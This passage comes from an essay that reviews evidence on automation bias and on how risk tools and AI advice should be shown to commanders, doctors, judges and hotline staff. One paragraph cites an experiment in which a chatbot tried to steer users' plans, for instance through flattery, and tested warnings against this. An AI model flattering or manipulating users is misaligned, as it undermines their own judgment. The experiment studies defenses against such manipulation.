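Changing one's mind could be reasonable, because someone who is 70 percent sure and believes that the robot is right 90 percent of the time should accept its answer. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was accurate without any evidence of its record. An officer could do better if he knew how often a system had been wrong, but nobody can tell him unless the military compares the system's identifications with what investigators later find.

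Experience with AI may somewhat reduce people's overreliance on it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Participants also relied on the advice more when the task was hard or when the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

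That pattern is worrying for an organisation that adopts AI quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 US personnel were using Maven by September 2026, up from about 20,000 in May 2025, so many of them must be fairly new to it. But the participants in both studies were members of the public with no training in identifying targets. A trained analyst who has just watched an hour of video has better reasons to trust her own view than someone who saw a picture for less than a second.

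### Doctors with an AI adviser

Doctors have much more relevant training, but they still defer to AI when it is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. They scored 73 percent on diagnosis, compared with 85 percent for the doctors given correct advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

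The same willingness to follow advice helps when the advice is good. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2025, 92 American doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference works, and took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors had to choose tests and treatments, which is closer to weighing benefit against harm than a diagnostic quiz is. But experts set the marking scheme, so a high score means that a doctor weighed benefit and harm as the experts would, and a real patient might weigh them differently.

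Two larger studies tested AI on real patients. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The assistant, built with OpenAI's models, checked clinicians' notes and interrupted them only when it found a probable mistake. Over almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Later, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the assistant said they didn't feel better, compared with 4.3 percent in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance. As with the older risk scores, the evidence of an effect on what clinicians did was much stronger than the evidence of an effect on patients.

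The other study dealt with the problem of too many cases. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In a trial of more than 100,000 women led by Kristina Lång, an AI system scored each image for risk, and most of the low-scoring images went to one radiologist instead of two. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, and they found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without AI. The final results, from early 2026, covered cancers that appeared between screenings, which the readers had often missed. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it, so reducing human review did no detectable harm.

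This is the best evidence that AI can safely decide where people should direct their attention. To get it, the researchers had to randomise the women and wait two years to see who developed cancer, including among those the AI had rated as low risk. Maven could in principle sort targets in the same way and send the doubtful ones to more reviewers. But to test this, the military would have to investigate a sample of the strikes that seemed safe, and in Afghanistan investigators on the ground often found casualties that aerial video had missed.

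### If the AI knows better, who should weigh?

AI can now do some tasks without a doctor. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI made the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. A gap this large changes the case for human review, because if doctors who disagree with the system about a diagnosis are usually wrong, letting them overrule it freely will harm patients, as Meehl would have predicted.

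But the AI improves only the estimate of the probability of disease. The treatment threshold still depends on the patient's values, though better diagnosis can make those values matter less often. Suppose a doctor can say only that each of 100 patients has a 50 percent chance of an infection. A patient with a threshold of 20 percent should then take the drug, while one with a threshold of 70 percent should refuse it. If an AI then separates the 100 into 50 patients with a 95 percent chance and 50 with a 5 percent chance, both patients would take the drug if they were in the first group and refuse it if they were in the second, even though they still disagree about how bad the side effects are.

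This works only where better information can bring the probability close to zero or one. A disease is either present or not, so a good enough test can find it. But whether a woman with atrial fibrillation will have a stroke next year depends partly on chance, so even a perfect model might put her risk at 4 percent. Virginia's tool and the researchers' more complex model both ranked offenders little better than chance. A commander who knew for certain that a strike would kill twelve people would still have to decide whether destroying the headquarters was worth twelve lives. As estimates improve, more of the remaining disagreement in such cases is about values.

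One argument for letting a system that estimates so well do the weighing too is that it would be consistent, unlike the officers and academics in Statman and colleagues' survey. *Judge AI*, an experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025), suggests what that consistency might look like. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side the precedent favored. GPT-4o responded to precedent and hardly at all to sympathy, the opposite of what the judges had done.

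Many lawyers would say that the model behaved as a judge should. But leniency towards young defendants in Virginia also looked like a departure from the rules, and many courts consider it legitimate. Deciding whether sympathy is an error or a legitimate reason means deciding what should count in a ruling. The model's treatment of sympathy came from its training, which no legislature had approved, and a newer model could treat it differently. There is also much less randomised evidence on judges who receive AI advice than on doctors who do. The Dane County trial tested a simple formula, and the language model described earlier never advised anybody.

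An AI recommendation can contain an unstated choice about how to weigh harms. If a system learned to recommend antibiotics from past prescriptions, its threshold for treatment is some mixture of the thresholds earlier doctors thought best.

### Which lessons still apply?

The lesson that applies most directly to AI is that estimates need to be checked against outcomes. The Pentagon never systematically compared the CDM's estimates with the deaths that followed, and it isn't clear that anyone does so for Maven. Checking matters more now because an officer could see that the old formula left out passers-by, whereas comparing a learned model's output with real outcomes is almost the only way to discover what it misses.

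AI, though, is likely to have more influence than the older tools did. Doctors in California seldom opened their stroke calculator, and Virginia's judges often disregarded the ticked box. They could ignore the tools because the patient or the defendant was in front of them anyway. A commander can't ignore Maven if he learned about the target from it. Even if he rejects some of the targets on its list, he can't consider any that it left off.

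For the same reason, the methods that worked for the older tools can mislead. A trial like the one in Dane County, with strike plans instead of bail cases, would show whether officers weigh harm differently when they see an AI's recommendation. It would miss the effect that was largest in Somalia, where most of the additional deaths came from strikes that no one would have been considering two years earlier. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign whole units or periods to operate with or without the system, and count all the harm and all the military results.

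Meehl's advice about overrides also needs revising. He assumed that the forecaster knows everything in the formula and sometimes one more fact, such as the broken leg. An officer who sees a yellow box on a screen has far less information than a system that draws on 179 sources, so his disagreement is weaker evidence that the system is wrong. He can still add information if he has time to check sources the system doesn't use, rather than the same data again. In Minab, a search for the school's website would have done this.

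Finally, evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. HAS-BLED has the same nine points it had in 2010, so a study from that year still applies to it. The Pentagon is replacing the language model inside Maven because of a contract dispute, and AI companies release new versions every few months. Researchers who found that one model was well calibrated, or that officers trusted it about the right amount, would have to repeat the test for its successor.

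## Which features help a tool inform judgment without replacing it?

Evidence about one AI model can go out of date within months, but the screen on which people read its output may stay the same for years. The screen's designer decides whether a commander, doctor or judge sees the estimate before forming a view, whether a recommendation comes with it, and what appears beside it. In experiments reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), such choices affected the accuracy of people's predictions about as much as changing the tool's own accuracy by 3 to 4 percent would have.

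### Judging before looking

A person who sees a score first may use it as the starting point for judging the rest of the file. Asking for her own judgment before showing her the score gives her a reason to read the file properly.

Green and Chen compared this with other ways of presenting a risk score. They asked 1,156 people to predict whether released defendants would be arrested or miss court, and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would default. In each setting, one group saw no score and another saw it as a plain percentage. A third group found the score already filled in as their answer, a fourth saw it with an explanation, and a fifth learned the real outcome after each case. The last group made their own prediction before seeing the score and could then revise that prediction.

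Each prediction scored 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If someone put a defendant's risk of missing court at 30 percent and the defendant then missed court, the prediction scored 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51. In the bail setting, unaided people averaged 0.750 and the tool averaged 0.803. People who judged first and then saw the tool's estimate averaged 0.782, which closed (0.782 − 0.750) ÷ (0.803 − 0.750), or 60 percent, of the gap between unaided people and the tool.

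| What people saw | Gap closed, bail | Gap closed, loans |
|---|---|---|
| The score as a plain number | 46% | 68% |
| The score after their own prediction | 60% | 82% |
| The score, then the real outcome of each case | 1% | 33% |

Neither the explanation nor the filled-in form did reliably better or worse than the plain number. With the plain number, people's predictions exceeded the score by 2.3 percentage points more for Black defendants than for white ones. Judging first also narrowed that gap to 0.6 points.

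Much of the benefit seems to have come from practice. In the bail setting, people's predictions before seeing a defendant's score already averaged 0.772, almost the same as those of people who could see it. Seeing the tool's figures for earlier defendants apparently taught them to estimate risk better on their own.

Experts may learn less from a tool, because they hold their first opinions more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a second opinion would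 help most. But the radiologists who saw the AI's findings immediately were only marginally more accurate, because they accepted its mistakes too.

People who judge first can also end up using the tool for reassurance. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted an AI's triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgment.

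These studies concern predictions and diagnoses, which have right answers. A commander has more reason to fear that the estimate will lead him to neglect the value of the target. He could take the equivalent step by writing down what the headquarters is worth, and why, before he sees either the casualty estimate or the NCV. That should make it harder to skip the question of the target's value, though this extrapolates from studies involving bail and dogs.

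### Do prompts to think again work?

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately, while others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

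When the AI was wrong, only 8 percent of the people who saw its advice at once picked the right ingredient, compared with 27 percent with a forcing step and 49 percent with no AI. The forcing steps therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, they made no difference (57 percent correct against 56). People also tended to trust and like a design less the better it protected them.

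Later tests have had mixed results. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance by flattery. Without protection, they went along with it 71.7 percent of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warning. The experiment had 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the result is still a reason to doubt that requiring more effort from users always protects them better.

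*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people received only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. They relied less on wrong suggestions than people given no explanation, but full explanations worked even better. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, where people can check an explanation immediately. A judge can't check an explanation of a reoffending score that way, which may be why explanations didn't help in Green and Chen's experiments.

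If so, a prompt should direct people to a fact they can check. Prompting them to look up the building's current use might have saved the school in Minab, while prompting them to explain why they agreed probably wouldn't have.

### An estimate without advice

A system can leave the weighing of harms to people by supplying only evidence. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI decision support, considers this approach but adds that even evidence isn't neutral. A tool that reports bleeding but not strokes directs the doctor's attention toward bleeding.

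The best experimental evidence for withholding advice comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to decide whether to send medical help or the police in response to invented calls about men in a mental health crisis. They told participants to send the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. They had deliberately trained one AI to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some participants received its output as advice to call the police, and others as a flag for risk of violence.

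Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. With the biased model's advice, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men. Advice to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 74 percent. A flag from the same model produced no clear bias and had no detectable effect on clinicians' odds of calling the police.

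Good advice also had less influence when the AI gave it as a flag instead of a recommendation. When the AI was unbiased, its recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds by 2.74 and its flag by 1.57. Withholding the recommendation makes a tool less influential, and whether that helps depends on how good the tool is.

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians had to choose a combination of fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Five experts had rated every option beforehand.

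| Advice from the AI | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, but physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid. That is surprising, because physicians who always followed the recommendations would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8 percent of the time. Many instead chose a plan next to the recommended one, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the drugs. Several said that a recommendation they disagreed with had made them look at the patient again. Physicians given several options complained of confusion, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

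The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different changes. Sivaraman and colleagues replaced one instruction with a list of options, which took more effort to read, and none of their groups received an estimate alone. Adam and colleagues replaced one short sentence with another. A single risk figure is as simple as a single recommendation, so the sepsis results are more a reason to avoid clutter than a reason to tell doctors what to do. The physicians in the sepsis study also had many possible treatments and could follow the AI's recommendation in part, which a commander who must approve or refuse a strike often can't do.

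### Ranges and matching formats

A single figure looks more exact than it is, while a range can help people decide whether to gather more information. Suppose a commander would accept up to ten casualties in an attack on the headquarters. An estimate of two to six is within that limit, so the commander doesn't need a more precise one. An estimate of two to fifteen is a reason to look at the street again before deciding.

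The evidence that such displays change decisions is weaker than the argument for using them. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than people who saw only an explanation. This is a weak test of ranges, because the message showed confidence in a suggestion rather than a range around a risk. But ranges also didn't eliminate quantification fixation in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Wording may matter more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that warnings reduced how much bias people picked up from an AI, and that stressing its risk of error worked better than stressing its accuracy. Ranges also have a drawback, because an officer who already wants to strike can quote the lower end.

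The evidence is better for describing both sides of a trade-off in the same form. In the promotion experiment described earlier, the format hardly mattered as long as both considerations had the same one. This is easy for a doctor, who can count both strokes and bleeds per hundred patients, but harder for a commander, because nobody can calculate the value of a headquarters. Inventing a number for it would match the formats but create false precision. Wright's grid avoids that by rating both sides in words, but it loses detail about how many casualties to expect. A briefing could print the casualty estimate beside its verbal rating, though readers might then give the number extra weight again.

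### One bleeding risk, three displays

Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation has a 12 percent chance of a major bleed over the next three years if he takes an anticoagulant. His doctor could see any of these displays (all the figures are invented):

| Display | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|
| Bare number | Risk of major bleeding: 12% |
| Number with a flag | Risk of major bleeding: 12%. Do not treat |
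| Range beside the benefit | Of 100 similar patients, with the drug: 12 bleeds (likely range 9 to 15) and 5 strokes. Without it: 8 bleeds and 15 strokes |

The drug adds four bleeds per hundred patients and prevents ten strokes, so a patient who considers them equally bad should take it.

With the bare number, the doctor has a figure for the harm but perhaps only the word "worthwhile" for the benefit. Quantification fixation would then push her towards withholding the drug. So would the effect in Green and Chen's later loan experiment, where a risk figure made people stricter. She might also blame the drug for all twelve bleeds. But if she had guessed 25 percent, as doctors who overestimate risks might, the figure could reassure her. She may also ignore it, since estimates of bleeding risk have had little influence on who gets an anticoagulant.

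The flag should have a stronger effect. If half of all doctors would have withheld the drug without it, an effect as large as the one on Adam and colleagues' clinicians would raise that to about three quarters. The size of the effect is a guess, because prescribing for a patient in the room is a different task from responding to a fictional emergency call. The flag also applies the same weighting of bleeds against strokes to every patient. It is right only for patients who consider a bleed more than two and a half times as bad as a stroke (10 ÷ 4), and the doctor can't tell that from the screen.

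The third display puts harm and benefit in the same form and separates the bleeds the drug causes from those that would happen anyway. If the other figures are exact, the drug adds between one and seven bleeds. A more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision of a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a stroke, because even seven bleeds are fewer than the ten strokes prevented. But it might if he considers a bleed twice as bad as a stroke, because the added harm then equals two to fourteen strokes.

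Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this display would bias the choice least. But it has seven figures instead of the first display's one, and the sepsis physicians' complaints suggest that some doctors would find it tiring. None of the experiments in this section tested the whole combination. They also didn't measure whether the treatment matched what the patient cared about, which is the purpose of showing both sides.

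### When the scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether trained staff notice a tool's errors at work, which experiments with invented cases can't show. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or mistreatment to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be taken into care or become the subject of another report. If the score for predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

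The county later discovered that the software had been reading some records as zero. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 10,946 calls. The score that staff saw was too low for 53 percent of the calls, too high for 24 percent and exactly right for 22 percent, although most of the errors were small.

Staff investigated some calls more often than others with the same displayed score, so they were not simply obeying it. The researchers' first analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of the calls that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Among the investigated families, more than half of those in the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of those in the second, so staff were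 detecting real danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

Staff had more trouble with the supervisor rule. They investigated 66 percent of the flagged calls and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They caught some of the false alarms, but the later analysis found hints that mistaken flags led to needless investigations. Only 41 calls were flagged by mistake, too few to be sure.

The fault didn't occur at random, so the affected families may have differed in other ways. Staff must still have used information besides the score. They heard the caller, could open the original records, and in many cases had learned the job before the tool existed. People in the targeting experiments, who deferred to a robot's random advice, had only their memory of a picture to check it against. The hotline result is therefore good evidence that people can catch errors when they have an independent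 source and time to read it, but we can infer little from it about an officer whose only source is the system he is supposed to check.

### Review above the cutoff, judgment below it

A score above the hotline's cutoff triggered a review, in which a second person had to agree before staff could close the case. A low score didn't automatically close a case, and staff still investigated around 30 percent of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. After the hotline adopted the tool, the share of investigations that led to services rose from 14 to 17 percent, and the share that reopened an earlier case rose from 11 to 16 percent. These are only before-and-after figures, but they don't suggest that the cutoff wasted investigators' time.

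Even a cutoff of this kind favours one outcome. Hotline staff needed a signature to leave a flagged family alone but not to investigate it, which made it easier to err by investigating too much. Favouring investigation may be right when a child is in danger, but it puts families through unnecessary investigations.

The NCV also triggered a review, but strikes below it needed none, so officers could easily read the cutoff as permission. To counter this, a random share of the strikes below the cutoff could go to a second reviewer, who would have to state what the target was worth. Officers couldn't predict which strikes would be checked, so they would have a reason to weigh all of them. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a similar safeguard. A low score reduced the number of radiologists from two to one, so a radiologist still examined every case.

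### Keeping score

The researchers could study the hotline because the county had kept the displayed scores, the underlying records, the decisions and what happened to the families. Without such records, no one can see the tool's errors or the staff's. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments couldn't judge how accurate the tool or their own predictions were, however the score was presented. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), Green and Chen warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions adopt a tool because human judgment is unreliable and then rely on the same people to catch the tool's mistakes.

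Giving people the results one at a time can backfire, though. Among participants given a score, those who also learned each defendant's real outcome did worst. A defendant either misses court or doesn't, and after the first case many participants began to predict risks of 0 or 100 percent. But a 30 percent estimate isn't wrong just because the defendant turns up for trial. It would make more sense to tell a judge that, of the last hundred defendants with a score of 30 percent, 33 missed court. Pooled results would also show a commander how well calibrated the casualty estimates are, a check the Pentagon never made systematically.

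A record of overrides should also show whether the judge doubted the estimate or accepted it and chose to be merciful, because later outcomes can show whether her doubts were justified but can't settle whether mercy was. Researchers in Virginia had to infer from years of sentences which overrides were acts of mercy, though the form could have included a box for the judge's reason. The stated reasons wouldn't be fully reliable, since a judge who expects criticism may write whatever is easiest to defend.

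Outcomes are also missing where they matter most, because the county learned much less about the homes it didn't investigate than about those it did. To find out whether low scores are safe to rely on, someone has to follow up a sample of low-scoring cases, which costs money and, at a hotline, means intruding on families who have given no cause for it.

### What the safeguards cost

Some of these features add little or no time. The radiologists who diagnosed first took no longer than those who didn't. A 30-second pause on each of the thousand targets that US forces hit on the first day in Iran would have added about eight hours of staff time, or 25 minutes for each person in a cell of twenty. Checking what each building was used for, which is the step that catches errors, would have taken far longer. Second reviewers and follow-up investigations need staff, and the office that might have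 supplied them for US strikes had shrunk to nine people.

Lost accuracy is harder to see. In every version of Green and Chen's experiments, people who had the score still predicted worse than the score alone. Buçinca and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by forcing people to think. Forcing raised correct answers by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Since it left overall accuracy almost unchanged, it must have lowered correct answers by about 5 points when the AI was right. Forcing therefore improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time (19 × 0.21 ≈ 5 × 0.79). With an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time, people would get nearly four fewer answers right in every hundred. The 5-point loss could be partly chance, and people might behave differently with a better AI, but it makes sense that a safeguard against trusting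 an estimate would reduce accuracy more when the estimate is better.

But counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose wrongly approving a strike on a family's home is ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting a strike on a real headquarters. Then the same forcing step is worth having even with the AI that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, because the errors the step prevents are together about twice as bad as the errors it causes.
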